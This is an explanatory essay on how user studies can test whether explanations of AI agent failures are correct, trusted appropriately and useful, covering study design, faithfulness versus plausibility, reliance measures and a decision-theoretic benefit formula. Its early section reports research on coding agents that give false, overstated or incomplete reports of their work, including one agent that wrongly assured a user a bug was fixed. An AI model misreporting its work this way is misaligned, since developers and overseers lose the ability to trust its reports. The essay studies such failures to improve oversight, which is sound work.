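# Can user studies show that explanations of AI agents are trustworthy and useful to developers?

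## What an explanation of an agent is, and what it means to validate one

An AI agent is a language model that works in steps towards a goal, calling tools and acting on their results. A coding agent, for instance, reads files, edits them, runs the tests and uses the output to choose its next action. The software around the agent usually keeps a trace, which records the messages, tool calls and tool results of one run in order. When a run goes wrong, a developer has to work out what happened, and she may use an explanation, which is any account of what the agent did or why it failed. Researchers have begun to test such explanations in user studies, which are experiments with people.

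Developers want explanations largely because the traces are long. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) describes a loop that can run for dozens or hundreds of steps, each with the model's written reasoning, its proposed action, the action it took and the result. A long trace can exceed 100,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), most of which have nothing to do with the failure. *TRAJDEBUG* (2026), which presents a method for finding the decisive error in a run, reports that runs average about 120 steps on SWE-Bench Pro, a set of long software tasks. In *Interactive Debugging and Steering of Multi-Agent AI Systems* (Epperson, Fourney and colleagues, 2025), a team of agents exchanged 71 messages, about 6,400 words of log, over a single trivia question about a baseball player's 1977 season, and answered it wrongly. The developers interviewed for the paper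 were saving such logs as one text file and reading them through afterwards.

Ordinary programs often stop with an error at the faulty line, but an agent can misread an instruction in its first step and carry on to the end, which makes the length of a run matter more. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,518 runs in which human annotators had marked the first mistake. The agents went on to solve the task in only 30.5% of these runs, and in 38.5% they never detected the mistake.

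### Four kinds of explanation

The easiest explanation to obtain is the agent's own report of its work. Developers who hand over a task and come back later often depend on this report, but it can be wrong. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which a user complained of missing database tables. The agent added code and assured the user that the tables would now exist, but the user restarted the server and got the same errors. The agent discovered only when challenged that its routine discarded every database command, because each block of commands began with a comment. Of 435 reports sampled from real coding sessions, 37% contained at least one false or unsupported claim. Overstated success was the most common fault in a separate collection of claims that users had challenged and agents had then retracted,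 though this collection can include only errors that users noticed.

Reports also leave things out. In *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked a language model 4,799 questions about the state of 37 coding tasks, covering what had failed, what had changed and what risks remained. The model answered 92.7% correctly with the full execution record, but only 52.0% with the agents' reports alone. Often the report mentioned the event but gave too little detail to answer the question. Because the reader was a model, these figures measure what the reports contain, not what a developer would learn from them.

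Another kind of explanation is a summary or picture of the trace. *AgentGUI* (2026), in a short survey of such tools, mentions one that draws a live coding session as a branching graph of tool calls. *DiLLS* (Sheng, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that arranges a run in three layers: the overall plan, the actions under each part of it, and the logged operations under each action. The design came out of interviews with eight developers, who described first getting an overview, then looking for the failure, then reading around it to see what it meant. A language model that writes a summary can omit or invent a tool call, whereas a program that draws a graph directly from the log can omit one but should not invent one.

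*A Theoretical Framework for AI Models Explainability with Application in Biomedicine* (Rizzo, Veneri et al., 2022) defines an explanation as an answer to a "why" question, made up of evidence from a model and an interpretation of that evidence. By that stricter standard, a graph on its own is only evidence, and the developer has to supply the interpretation.

When another model writes a diagnosis after a run, it interprets the run for the developer. *XAI for Coding Agent Failures* (Joshi, 2026) describes a system for coding agents that uses GPT-4 to sort a failed run into one of five categories and explain the root cause, how it led to the failure and what to change, alongside a diagram of the run. The diagnosing model has to work from the same long trace as the developer, and it may also fail to follow it. Rahman and colleagues asked six large models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6,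 to find the first mistake in a run. The best score was 26.8% on software engineering tasks and 32.3% on computer use. A far smaller model that they trained for the purpose did better, so diagnoses may improve, but for now developers can't assume that a fluent diagnosis is correct.

Finally, some tools let the developer rerun the agent with changes. AGDebugger, built by Epperson and colleagues, saves the agents' state before each message, so a developer can go back, rewrite a message and watch the agents continue from there. The tool doesn't explain the failure, so the developer has to guess the cause and test that guess with an edit. Agents vary from run to run even when nobody changes anything, as Huo and colleagues stress, so one success after an edit is weak evidence that the edit fixed the failure.

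### One failure and two explanations of it

Take an invented case. A finance team asks an agent to total a quarter's sales from a file. One column of the file holds the price per unit and another the full value of each sale. At step 9 a request to the file server times out; the agent tries again and gets the whole file. At step 14 it writes a script that adds up the unit prices. Nothing crashes. After 60 steps the agent enters the total and reports success, and a week later an accountant notices that the figure is much too low. The developer might receive this explanation:

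> The connection to the file server timed out, so the agent totalled an incomplete file. Run it again when the network is stable.

Or she might receive this one:

> At step 14, the script maps "amount" to column index 3 (unit_price) instead of 5 (line_total). The resulting sum carries through unchanged to step 58. The assertion at step 31 misses the error because it checks type, not value.

The explanation that the network was at fault is wrong, and the one about the column is right. The wrong one is much more comprehensible, meaning that it is easier to understand, whether or not it is true. It is also quite plausible, a word that *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) uses for how convincing an explanation is to people. The trace does contain a timeout, and missing rows would make the total too low.

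An explanation is correct if its claims about the run, the failure or the fix are true. Judging this requires ground truth, meaning the true cause of the failure, from a source independent of the explanation, but definitions of "the true cause" differ. *DeFA* (2026), a method for tracing agents' failures to a step, tests whether a correct alternative was available at that step and whether taking it, with the run continuing from there, would have turned failure into success. Step 14 passes this test because using the right column there would have corrected the total, whereas the total would have been just as wrong without the timeout. A proper check at step 31 might also have saved the run, and when several steps qualify, the method has to select the one that explains the failure most directly. Rahman and colleagues instead look for the earliest decision that was wrong given what the agent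 knew at the time and that led away from any solution. If the agent had skipped the file's column descriptions at step 6, the two definitions could lead to different steps. Experimenters therefore have to choose a definition before they mark explanations right or wrong.

Faithfulness is the part of correctness that concerns the process which actually produced the behaviour. Suppose the developer also learns that the agent chose unit prices "because it took 'amount' to mean price". The claim about the column stays true, but this further claim may be false, even if the agent wrote those very words in the trace, since a model's written reasoning need not be what determined its choice. Jacovi and Goldberg warn that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case of all, and give the example of a judge who believes that she is reading a prediction model's real reasons for expecting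 someone to reoffend. (Yang and colleagues use "unfaithful" more broadly, for any false or unsupported claim by an agent about its work. Most of what they count is a failure of correctness in general.)

Trust in an explanation is a developer's willingness to rely on it, as she reports it or as her behaviour shows it, while trustworthiness is whether the explanation deserves that reliance. The timeout story could easily have one without the other. *On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development* (Baltes, Speith and colleagues, 2025) takes this distinction from psychology and philosophy, where trust is an attitude and trustworthiness is a property of whatever one trusts. Baltes and colleagues also object to inferring trust from acceptance alone, because people accept things for other reasons. For example, a developer with a deadline in ten minutes may rerun the agent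 on a diagnosis she doubts.

Ideally, people's reliance is calibrated, meaning that they accept explanations when they are right and reject them when they are wrong. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of ways to measure calibrated reliance, calls the two kinds of failure over-reliance (accepting wrong advice) and under-reliance (rejecting right advice). Measuring calibrated reliance requires both how often people accept correct output and how often they catch incorrect output, as *From Process to Evidence* (2026) notes for lawyers using AI.

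A single number can't show how well developers tell right diagnoses from wrong ones, so a study should report both how often they accept right diagnoses and how often they reject wrong ones. Suppose 12 of 20 diagnoses are right. A developer who accepts all 20 makes 12 good decisions but catches none of the wrong diagnoses. A colleague who accepts nine of the right diagnoses and rejects six of the wrong ones makes 15 good decisions, although she accepts fewer right diagnoses. If 19 of the 20 diagnoses were right, the developer who accepts everything would make 19 good decisions without distinguishing right diagnoses from wrong ones.

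Utility is how much better a developer finds or fixes failures with an explanation than without it. The timeout explanation leads her to rerun the task, which returns the same wrong total. The dense explanation could save her an afternoon, or no time at all if she gives up halfway and opens the trace. Utility depends only partly on correctness. A diagnosis that blamed a wrong date filter at step 14 would be false, but it would send her to the right script, where she might well spot the column error herself.

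### The parts of a user study

*A practical guide to controlled experiments of software engineering tools* (Ko, LaToza and Burnett, 2013) describes the standard form of such an experiment. The researchers recruit participants who resemble the tool's intended users, in this case people who build or run agents. Each participant gets a task, such as finding out why the sales total is wrong and fixing it. The conditions are the situations being compared. For example, some participants get the trace and a diagnosis, while others get only the trace. The baseline is what the comparison group gets, here the trace alone. An outcome measure is what the researchers record, such as the minutes taken, whether the participant named the column, or whether the repaired agent now produces the right total. Ideally, the researchers assign participants to conditions at random and keep everything except the tool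 the same, so that a clear difference in the outcome can only come from the tool.

The meaning of a good result depends largely on the baseline. Sheng and colleagues compared their layered summary with a version of the same system that showed only the lowest layer, the logged operations. Joshi used two baselines: the raw trace, and the trace plus an explanation from a general-purpose chatbot of the participant's choice. The chatbot baseline is more informative because any developer can paste a log into a chatbot. If an explanation beats only the raw log, the result may show only that some help is better than none.

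Researchers also have to choose whether each participant sees one condition or all of them. If each participant sees only one, nothing carries over between conditions, but developers differ enormously in skill, and in a small study the better debuggers may happen to land in the same group. If everyone sees all the conditions (a within-subjects design), researchers can compare each person with herself and need fewer people. However, a developer who has once found a wrong column will check the columns first next time, with or without an explanation, so she needs a new failure for each condition. Because participants learn and get tired as they go, researchers also have to vary the order of the conditions. They have to vary which failure goes with which condition too (counterbalancing), because a new tool that was always paired with the easy failure would look better than it is.

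Joshi's study uses this within-subjects design. Twenty participants, half of them developers and half from roles such as product management and design, each saw three different failures, one per condition, in random order. The outcomes were how long they took to understand the failure, whether they identified its root cause, how two expert reviewers rated the quality of their proposed fix, and how confident they felt. Confidence measures the participant's state of mind. The other three outcomes come closer to measuring utility, although proposing a fix is less than repairing an agent and seeing it work.

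Whether explanations are "trustworthy and useful to developers" is therefore three questions that need different evidence: whether the explanation is true, whether developers rely on it appropriately by accepting it when it is true and rejecting it when it is false, and whether they repair more failures with it than without it. A developer who rejects the false timeout explanation has relied on it appropriately, but she may still never find the column.

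## What experiments with people can establish in principle

Suppose a researcher shows fifty developers both explanations of the wrong sales total and asks which one better describes what the agent did. Many might choose the timeout explanation, because it is easy to follow and the trace does contain a timeout. The researcher would learn which explanation developers find more convincing, but not whether the timeout caused the error. Asking fifty more developers would not help, because they would be judging from the same text.

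### Judging an explanation by reading it

Jacovi and Goldberg argue that, as a general rule, researchers should not test faithfulness by asking people how good an explanation is. To recognise a faithful explanation, a person would have to compare it with the process it describes, and someone who already understood that process would not need the explanation. Participants see the explanation, and usually the model's input and output, so they can judge only whether the explanation is plausible. Rizzo and colleagues likewise hold that user studies can assess plausibility but not faithfulness.

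Jacovi and Goldberg also reject a common substitute, which is to measure how closely the real explanation matches an ideal one that a person wrote in advance. The person writes what the model should have considered, but a model that went wrong may have considered something else. The result of replacing step 14 and letting the run continue, however, does not depend on what anyone expected.

A measure of plausibility can even penalise a faithful explanation, because when a model works in a strange way, a faithful explanation of it looks strange too. Wang and Wang (2022) make this point in *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* and demonstrate it with a simple model that recognises handwritten digits by adding up weighted pixels, so each pixel's contribution can be calculated exactly. A popular test gives an explanation credit if the pixel it ranks highest lies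 inside a box around the digit. The exact contributions scored 100% on this test. Wang and Wang then altered the model so that a pixel in the top left corner contributed more than any other pixel, and added the same amount to the score for every digit. The model's answers stayed the same and the explanation was still exact, but its test score fell to 0%. Nobody rated anything in this experiment, but the test relies on a human expectation about which part of an image a model should use.

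Agents can also fail in strange ways, as when comments led to the missing database tables. A developer choosing between that cause and "the database was locked when the server started" might reasonably find the locked database more plausible.

Jacovi and Goldberg's objection has less force for claims about agents that participants can check against evidence. "Step 14 reads column 3" is a claim about the run, so a participant can check it by opening the script, and her verdict is as reliable as that check. A researcher who only wants to know whether the claim is true can open the script herself, which is cheaper than recruiting fifty people. The objection applies in full to claims that the trace can't settle, such as the claim that the agent chose the column "because it took 'amount' to mean price."

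One way to avoid the objection is forward simulation, in which participants use an explanation to predict what the model will do and the researcher compares their predictions with its actual behavior. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used this task to find out how much people notice when explanations are partly wrong. The 200 participants predicted how a simulated AI would classify graphs of data over time, helped by highlighting that supposedly marked the part of the graph the AI had used. The researchers had built the classifier, so they knew the right region and could make the highlighting overlap with it by 100, 85, 70 or 55%, depending on the group. Predictions were less accurate at 70% and 55% than at 100%, but the comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive. A prediction test of this size could therefore miss a moderate error in an explanation.

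Some participants also predicted well but described the wrong pattern when asked what the AI had used. Participants' ratings of their own experience tracked their accuracy only in the group given fully correct explanations. This is a problem for anyone who wants to use such ratings to check whether an explanation is correct, although Baer and colleagues treat both findings as exploratory.

### Scoring what people do with it

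A researcher can show participants agent failures whose causes she has already established, give explanations to some of the participants, and count how many in each group find the cause. Participants then don't have to judge whether an explanation is true. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) argue for this approach in *Position*, a critique of current research on explanations. They want studies to measure whether explanations improve performance at a task such as debugging, rather than whether users find them plausible, satisfying or faithful. They think this matters especially for generative models, whose explanations can sound coherent without reflecting what the model did.

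People can rate an explanation highly without performing better with it. Moraru, Biswas and Gadiraju (2026), in *Beyond the Traceback*, asked 103 people to repair a short Python program using either the standard error message or one of two kinds of rewrite by a language model. Participants found the concise rewrites clearer and less demanding than the standard messages, but the rewrites did not significantly improve how often people repaired the program, how quickly they did so, or how many attempts they needed. The ratings alone would have suggested a clear success, although the study could have missed a modest benefit to performance because each participant worked on only one program and each condition had about 35 people.

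Better user performance is evidence that an explanation is useful, but not that it is faithful to the model's reasoning. Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate this with a hypothetical system that supposedly highlights the words in a text that led the model to its answer. It actually highlights random content words when the answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users soon trust the answers with sensible-looking highlights and reject the others, so they do better with the system than without it, even though every highlight misrepresents the model's reasoning.

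*Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) reanalysed a study in which people used an AI to help them spot fake hotel reviews. Highlighting the words that mattered to the AI's prediction raised people's accuracy by 10 percentage points compared with no explanation. Highlighting random words raised it by 7 points, and the two estimates' uncertainty ranges overlap. Random highlights are a placebo explanation, because they have the form of an explanation but carry no information about the case. Had the study tested only the real highlights, a reader could easily have credited the whole improvement to what they revealed about the AI.

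The same caution applies to repairs. *When Passing Checks Do Not Establish Completion* (2026), a paper on coding agents, warns that a successful repair does not confirm every statement in the diagnosis, because a useful repair can coexist with a false explanation. For example, the false diagnosis of a date filter at step 14 could still send the developer to the right script. A researcher who knows the true cause can record separately whether the explanation was correct and whether the participant found the cause.

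### Three levels of evaluation

The conclusion a researcher wants to draw determines how closely an experiment must resemble real debugging. In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) distinguish three levels of evaluation based on whether people take part and how realistic their task is.

In application-grounded evaluation, the intended users do the real task or a shortened version of it. For explanations of agents, these users are developers who diagnose and repair agents. Such studies are expensive, but they directly test whether an explanation serves its purpose. An important baseline, suggested by Doshi-Velez and Kim, is how well people do with explanations from another person. A diagnosis tool might help developers much more than the raw trace does, but much less than five minutes with a colleague who has read the trace.

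Human-grounded evaluation tests explanations with people on a simplified task, often one simple enough for laypeople. It suits general questions, such as which kinds of explanation people understand best under time pressure. Participants might choose the better of two explanations, which raises the problem of the fifty developers again. They might instead do forward simulation, as in the experiment by Baer and colleagues, or counterfactual simulation, in which they say what would have to change for the model to give a different output. Counterfactual simulation resembles debugging, because a developer who can say what must change at step 14 to correct the total has nearly fixed the agent.

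Functionally-grounded evaluation uses no participants. The researcher calculates a stand-in for quality, such as how short an explanation is or how well it matches a known fault. Doshi-Velez and Kim recommend this mainly when earlier studies with people have validated the stand-in, when a method is still immature, or when an experiment on people would be unethical.

Evaluations that don't test real use are informative only if their results predict what happens in real use, and Doshi-Velez and Kim list the links between their levels of evaluation as open problems. Baer and colleagues tested one such link, between an explanation's measured correctness and what people can do with it, and found that it held only for fairly large differences in correctness. Moshkovitz and colleagues found user studies in only 11% of the 617 papers they examined. They propose treating every such link as a hypothesis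 to test separately for each task.

In studies of agents, a simplified task could easily leave out what makes the real one hard. A participant who is given a ten-step trace and told that it contains one mistake already knows more than the finance team did, since nobody there noticed a problem for a week.

### An explanation as an aid to a decision

Scoring performance also requires a definition of doing well. Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024), in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions*, use the definition from decision theory. A decision problem has an uncertain state of the world, a set of possible actions, some information about the state, and a rule that scores each action given the true state. In the sales example, the state is the true cause of the wrong total. The developer's possible actions are to rerun the agent, change the column or keep reading.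 Her information is the trace and perhaps a diagnosis, and the rule might give one point for the right repair and nothing for any other.

Participants need to know how their decisions will be judged. If the researcher doesn't say whether speed or accuracy counts, one developer may rerun the agent at once while another reads for an hour, and the difference between them reveals little about the explanation. Hullman and colleagues examined 39 studies of AI-assisted decisions that drew conclusions about people's shortcomings. Only 10 had given participants enough information, in at least one condition, to work out the best decision. Hullman and colleagues also distinguish bad decisions from bad outcomes. A developer who follows a diagnosis from a source that is right 95% of the time has made a sensible decision, even if this diagnosis turns out to be wrong.

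Guo and colleagues define an explanation's behavioural value as how much it improves people's decisions, measured as their average score with the explanation minus their average score without it. A researcher can estimate this value by assigning explanations at random. It is negative if people score worse on average with the explanation than without it.

They also prove a result that sounds odd at first: a perfectly rational person gains nothing from an explanation that someone has computed entirely from information she already has. With unlimited time and skill, she could have extracted everything relevant herself. Real developers can't do that with a trace of 100,000 tokens, so an explanation can help them by drawing attention to what they would have missed. (The proof does not cover tools that rerun an agent, because a rerun produces new evidence. Nor does it cover a diagnosing model that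 knows something about a software library that the developer does not.)

The possible benefit of an explanation therefore depends on how much people miss without it. In the hotel-review study, participants without explanations were not very good at spotting fakes, so explanations could have helped a lot. Guo and colleagues also reanalysed a study in which people judged whether product reviews were positive. The explanations there added little to what people had already worked out, and their effects on accuracy ranged from about −2 to +1 percentage points. In a blog post about this research, *Why does explainable AI miss the mark?*, Hullman says that without such a comparison, a study that finds no benefit is hard to interpret. The explanation may have been poor, or the task may have left it no room to help.

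The approach requires the researcher to name a decision. The decision is usually clear when an explanation covers a failure, but developers don't always have one in mind. A developer might read explanations of ten successful runs just to learn how her agent tends to behave. Moshkovitz and colleagues accept that understanding a model can be a goal in itself, and a score for a single repair would not measure that understanding.

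### How often an explanation has to be right

The definition of behavioural value is more informative if it allows for wrong explanations. Suppose a developer scores 1 if she finds the true cause of a failure and 0 if she doesn't, so her average score is her chance of finding it. Let *c* be the share of explanations that are correct. Let *a1* be her chance of finding the true cause when the explanation is correct, *a0* her chance when it is wrong, and *b* her chance with the trace alone.

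A correct explanation turns up with probability *c* and a wrong one with probability 1 − *c*, so her overall chance with explanations is *c·a1* + (1 − *c*)·*a0*. Subtracting her chance without them gives the benefit:

**benefit = c·a1 + (1 − c)·a0 − b**

With invented values, suppose the developer finds 40% of causes using the trace alone (*b* = 0.4) and 90% when she also has a correct explanation (*a1* = 0.9). With a wrong explanation she finds 10% (*a0* = 0.1), because she looks in the wrong place and runs out of time.

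| Share of explanations correct (c) | Causes found with explanations, per 100 failures | Causes found with the trace alone | Benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 40 | +0.50 |
| 0.6 | 58 | 40 | +0.18 |
| 0.375 | 40 | 40 | 0 |
| 0.307 | about 35 | 40 | about −0.05 |

The break-even share of correct explanations is (*b* − *a0*) / (*a1* − *a0*), here 0.3 / 0.8 = 0.375. Below that share, the developer would do better without the explanations. The value 0.307 is the share of correct explanations in a benchmark of automated program repair from *Detecting Incorrect LLM Explanations for Automated Program Repair* (Nguyen Tung, Tian and colleagues, 2026). The repair systems ran on older models and were not diagnosing agents, so the number is only an illustration.

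A researcher who wants a clean experiment may well check the diagnoses beforehand and show participants only the correct ones. She would then accurately measure a benefit of 0.5 for those explanations. That result would not apply to actual use, where nobody has removed the wrong diagnoses and the benefit could be anything from 0.5 to −0.3.

She can't fix this just by measuring *a0* in a separate experiment with only wrong explanations and putting both numbers into the formula, because people learn from what they see. Participants will probably check the trace less before accepting a diagnosis if the previous five were correct than if they were wrong. So *a1* and *a0* probably both depend on *c*, and the safest way to measure them is to show right and wrong explanations in about the proportion that developers would see in practice.

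Calibrated reliance enters the formula mainly through *a0*. If the developer could recognise every wrong explanation at once and go back to the trace, *a0* would equal *b*, and explanations would never make her worse off on average so long as the correct ones helped. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that explanations aid decisions when they let people verify the AI's answer. A diagnosis that names the script and the column is easier to check than one that blames the network, so on this view we would expect specific diagnoses to give a higher *a0*. Guo and colleagues disagree that verifiability is the key, and point out that information can help people decide even if it doesn't help them verify the answer in a particular case. For example, a developer who has been warned that the tool is often wrong on long traces might go back to the trace in time.

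The score so far treats all failures to find the cause alike, but a wrong repair is often worse than no repair because the developer closes the case and the agent keeps producing wrong totals. Suppose a wrong repair scores −0.5, and developers make wrong repairs in 10% of cases with the trace alone, 70% with a wrong explanation and 0% with a correct one. With the other invented values unchanged, the average score is 0.35 with the trace alone, −0.25 with a wrong explanation and 0.9 with a correct one. The break-even share rises from 0.375 to about 0.52.

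A clear average benefit can hide harm. When 60 of 100 explanations are correct, the developer finds 58 causes with the tool and 40 without it. In the 60 cases with correct explanations, she finds 54 causes instead of 24. In the 40 cases with wrong explanations, she finds 4 instead of 16, which is 12 fewer than she would have found alone. If those 40 failures include the dangerous ones, she may be better off without the tool.

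This breakdown assumes that the two groups of failures are equally hard, but a model may be more likely to misdiagnose failures that people also find difficult. If developers with the trace alone would find only 6 of the 40 causes that the model misdiagnosed, and 34 of the other 60, the average benefit would still be 0.18, but the wrong explanations would reduce the number of correct diagnoses by only 2. A researcher can tell these cases apart if the comparison group works on the same failures and she reports results separately for failures with right and wrong explanations.

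*From Program Slices to Causal Clarity* (Porbeck, Adriano and Giese, 2026) found a similar pattern with language models in place of developers. The models explained 12 software defects, then tried to repair them with and without the explanations. Each explanation got a score on six criteria, including whether it identified the problem and set out a clear causal chain. When the explanations drew on three kinds of debugging information, Grok-4.1-fast passed the test in 49.9% of its attempts, compared with 41.7% without an explanation. But with the lowest-scoring quarter of explanations, it passed in 37.6%. The contrast was sharper for DeepSeek-V3.2, which passed in 50.0% of attempts without an explanation, 89.1% with the highest-scoring quarter and 34.1% with the lowest.

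Each model made only 36 attempts without explanations, so the small drop for Grok could be due to chance. The low-scoring explanations may also be for harder defects, which the models would have repaired less often anyway.

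## Measuring trust: questionnaires and observed reliance

The harm from a wrong explanation depends largely on how readily developers accept it. Researchers can ask developers how much they trust an explanation or watch whether they act on it, and the results don't always match. Most experiments that compare the two methods predate agents and use simpler AI systems, such as programs that sort posts or photographs into two classes.

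### Asking people

The shortest questionnaire is a single statement with a scale. *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) asked people how much they agreed with "I trust this AI to assess the fat content of food", from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Other researchers use seven points, and *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows* (2026) includes a rating from 1 to 100. A finer scale doesn't clarify what a person means by a rating. A developer who gives a diagnosis tool 4 out of 5 may mean that its diagnoses are usually right, or just that she likes the company that makes it.

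Longer questionnaires are meant to separate these things. Papenmeier, Englebienne and Seifert (2019), in *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust in AI*, used one with 19 items. Some items cover how reliable and predictable the system seems, while others cover the system's engineers or the person's general readiness to trust. Measuring general readiness to trust matters because some people would rate any tool highly.

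Researchers check such questionnaires by testing whether answers to related items correlate. *What Needs Attention?* (2025) did this for a set of questions about what shapes developers' trust in their tools, and found that the answers fell into four groups instead of the original five. *Measuring and identifying factors of individuals' trust in Large Language Models* (2025) presents a scale with an emotional and a reasoned component. The correlation between the two was 0.55, so they overlap but are distinct. For example, someone may enjoy working with a model and still check everything it writes. These tests can show that a questionnaire measures something consistently, but not that people trust the right explanations, because no item depends on whether an explanation was true.

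Satisfaction and confidence are also separate measures. Satisfaction items ask whether the explanation was good enough for the reader, while confidence items, like the one in Joshi's study, ask how sure she is of her own answer. She may be sure because she checked the diagnosis against the trace, or because the diagnosis was well written. *Plausible Is Not Enough*, a survey of code reviewers by Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), recounts an experiment in which 47 people did security-related programming tasks. Those with an AI assistant wrote less secure code than those without one, but were more confident that it was secure.

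A questionnaire also has to specify what people are rating their trust in. In *Should We Trust (X)AI?*, Sperrle, El-Assady and colleagues (2020) reviewed 21 studies, 17 of which included explanations. Fifteen of the 21 measured trust in the model, but only three of the 17 measured trust in the explanation. Trust in an agent and trust in an explanation of its behavior can move in opposite directions. If a developer believes a diagnosis that her agent added up the wrong column, she should trust the diagnosis more and the agent less. An item such as "I trust the AI" would not make clear which of the two she should rate.

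### Watching what people do

The agreement rate, which is how often people go along with the system, is the usual behavioural measure of trust in the 97 user studies that Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) catalogue in *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI*. But people can agree with a system without relying on it. For example, a developer who had already spotted the wrong column would agree with a diagnosis that blames that column, and she would have given the same answer without the diagnosis.

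To exclude cases where a person already agreed with the system, a researcher can ask for an answer, show the explanation and ask again. Only a switch towards the explanation counts as reliance. Papenmeier and colleagues used this method and divided the number of switches by the number of chances to switch, meaning the cases where the person's first answer differed from the system's.

But asking people to answer first may change how they behave. Buçinca and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which people made the best decisions when they had to commit to an answer before seeing the AI's recommendation. A study that measures how often people switch answers may therefore make developers look more careful than they are at work, where they often read the diagnosis first.

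Researchers need ground truth and separate rates of over-reliance and under-reliance to tell whether a person was right to follow the system, because neither agreement nor switching shows this. Suppose the developers in two groups each judge 20 diagnoses, 12 right and 8 wrong. The invented numbers below are averages per developer.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnoses accepted | 12 of 20 (60%) | 12 of 20 (60%) |
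| Right diagnoses rejected | 1 of 12 (8%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| Wrong diagnoses accepted | 1 of 8 (13%) | 5 of 8 (63%) |
| Good decisions | 18 of 20 | 10 of 20 |

Group A can nearly always tell a right diagnosis from a wrong one, while group B does no better than chance. A researcher who recorded only agreement would miss this difference and report that the two groups trusted the tool equally.

Both rates are necessary even if the aim is only to reduce over-reliance. Suppose the tool now warns group B that its diagnoses may be wrong, and the group accepts 3 of the 8 wrong diagnoses instead of 5, but also only 4 of the 12 right ones instead of 7. Over-reliance has fallen, but the developers have become more suspicious without getting any better at judging, and they now make 9 good decisions instead of 10.

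### Experiments that compared the measures

Papenmeier and colleagues asked people to pick out offensive posts on social media. Participants first labelled 15 posts alone. They then labelled the same posts again, described as "very similar" ones, with a classifier's answers beside them. Each participant saw one of three classifiers, which were right 97%, 76% or 3% of the time. As an explanation, some participants saw the words that had most influenced the classifier highlighted, while others saw randomly chosen words highlighted or no highlighting. To check that the first kind of highlighting showed what had influenced the classifier, the researchers gave the classifier only the highlighted words. The most accurate classifier then gave the same answer as before for 98% of posts, compared with 74% when it got random words.

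The analysis covered 286 people. Reported trust depended mainly on how accurate the classifier was. For the most accurate one, the average was 3.0 without highlighting and 2.7 with either kind, so by the questionnaire, explanations reduced trust. People's behaviour pointed the other way:

| Highlighting (most accurate classifier) | Reported trust | Switched from a wrong answer to the classifier's right one | Switched from a right answer to the classifier's wrong one |
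|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0 | 26% | 6% |
| Random words | 2.7 | 19% | 17% |
| Faithful | 2.7 | 32% | 36% |

*(Switches are shares of the opportunities to make them.)*

People who saw faithful highlights were only slightly more likely to accept a correction than people who saw none, but six times as likely to adopt one of the classifier's mistakes. This suggests that even a faithful explanation can make reliance less well calibrated, perhaps because seeing which words the classifier used makes its answer look reasonable. The evidence is thin, however. A classifier that is right 97% of the time makes about one mistake in 15 posts, and each group had about 30 people, so each percentage in the last column is based on at most roughly 30 decisions. Papenmeier and colleagues describe the behavioural results as ambiguous and highly variable, and want further work to validate the measure.

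People may also respond to the mere presence of an explanation. Papenmeier and colleagues describe a 1978 psychology experiment by Ellen Langer and others in which people were more willing to grant a request when it came with a reason, and a nonsensical reason worked almost as well as a real one. The real reason did work better when granting the request had bigger consequences. In 2019, Malin Eiband and colleagues tested placebo explanations on 30 users of an AI system. Sperrle and colleagues report that trust differed little between the real explanations and the placebos, a result they call worrying.

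Thirty people are too few to rule out a moderate difference, and people do sometimes notice when an explanation is meaningless. Participants who used Papenmeier's 76%-accurate classifier reported average trust of 2.6 with faithful highlights and 2.2 with random ones. Still, a researcher who finds that developers trust an agent more when it explains itself should check whether they would trust it just as much with a placebo explanation.

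Buçinca and colleagues tested whether trust ratings predict how well people decide. Participants saw 24 photographs of meals and judged whether the share of fat was above a given level. A simulated AI gave recommendations, 75% of them correct, with two kinds of explanation. One showed four similar meals, and the other listed the ingredients the AI had supposedly recognised. A wrong recommendation usually came with a visible clue, such as a list that included bacon when the plate held beets.

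Of the 102 people in this experiment, 65 saw both kinds of explanation, ingredient lists and similar meals. They trusted the AI more with ingredient lists (3.68 out of 5) than with similar meals (3.44), and 63% preferred the lists. Their overall accuracy was about the same with both. But when the AI was wrong, they were right only 48% of the time with ingredient lists, compared with 63% with similar meals. There were only two possible answers, so they accepted 52% of the wrong recommendations with ingredient lists, the explanations they trusted more, and 37% with similar meals.

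Still, explanations raised both trust ratings (from 3.17 to 3.56) and accuracy (from 68% to 74%) compared with recommendations alone. Anyone who relied on the ratings would have been right to add explanations, but would have chosen the kind that left people more vulnerable to the AI's mistakes.

In a separate experiment, 183 people had to predict what the AI would decide, as in forward simulation. They trusted the AI more with similar meals (3.55 against 3.40), the reverse of the result among people who made their own decisions. Buçinca and colleagues think the prediction task forced people to study the explanations, while people making decisions could skim them. Eleven people who made the decisions while thinking aloud also mostly preferred the similar meals, possibly because talking about the explanations made them pay attention. This could distort studies of debugging tools, where thinking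 aloud is a standard method, because a developer who has to comment on every diagnosis may read it far more closely than she would in her normal work.

In *Is Ignorance Bliss?*, Han, Ektefaie and colleagues (2023) tested whether expertise protects people from plausible but unfaithful explanations. They showed 22 doctors and 22 computer science students pictures, including chest X-rays, with highlighting that supposedly marked what a model had used to classify each one. The highlighting fell either on the medically relevant area or somewhere else. Participants also saw a separate score indicating that the explanation was either very faithful to the model or hardly faithful at all. They then said whether they would recommend the model, on a scale coded from −2 (reject) to 2 (recommend).

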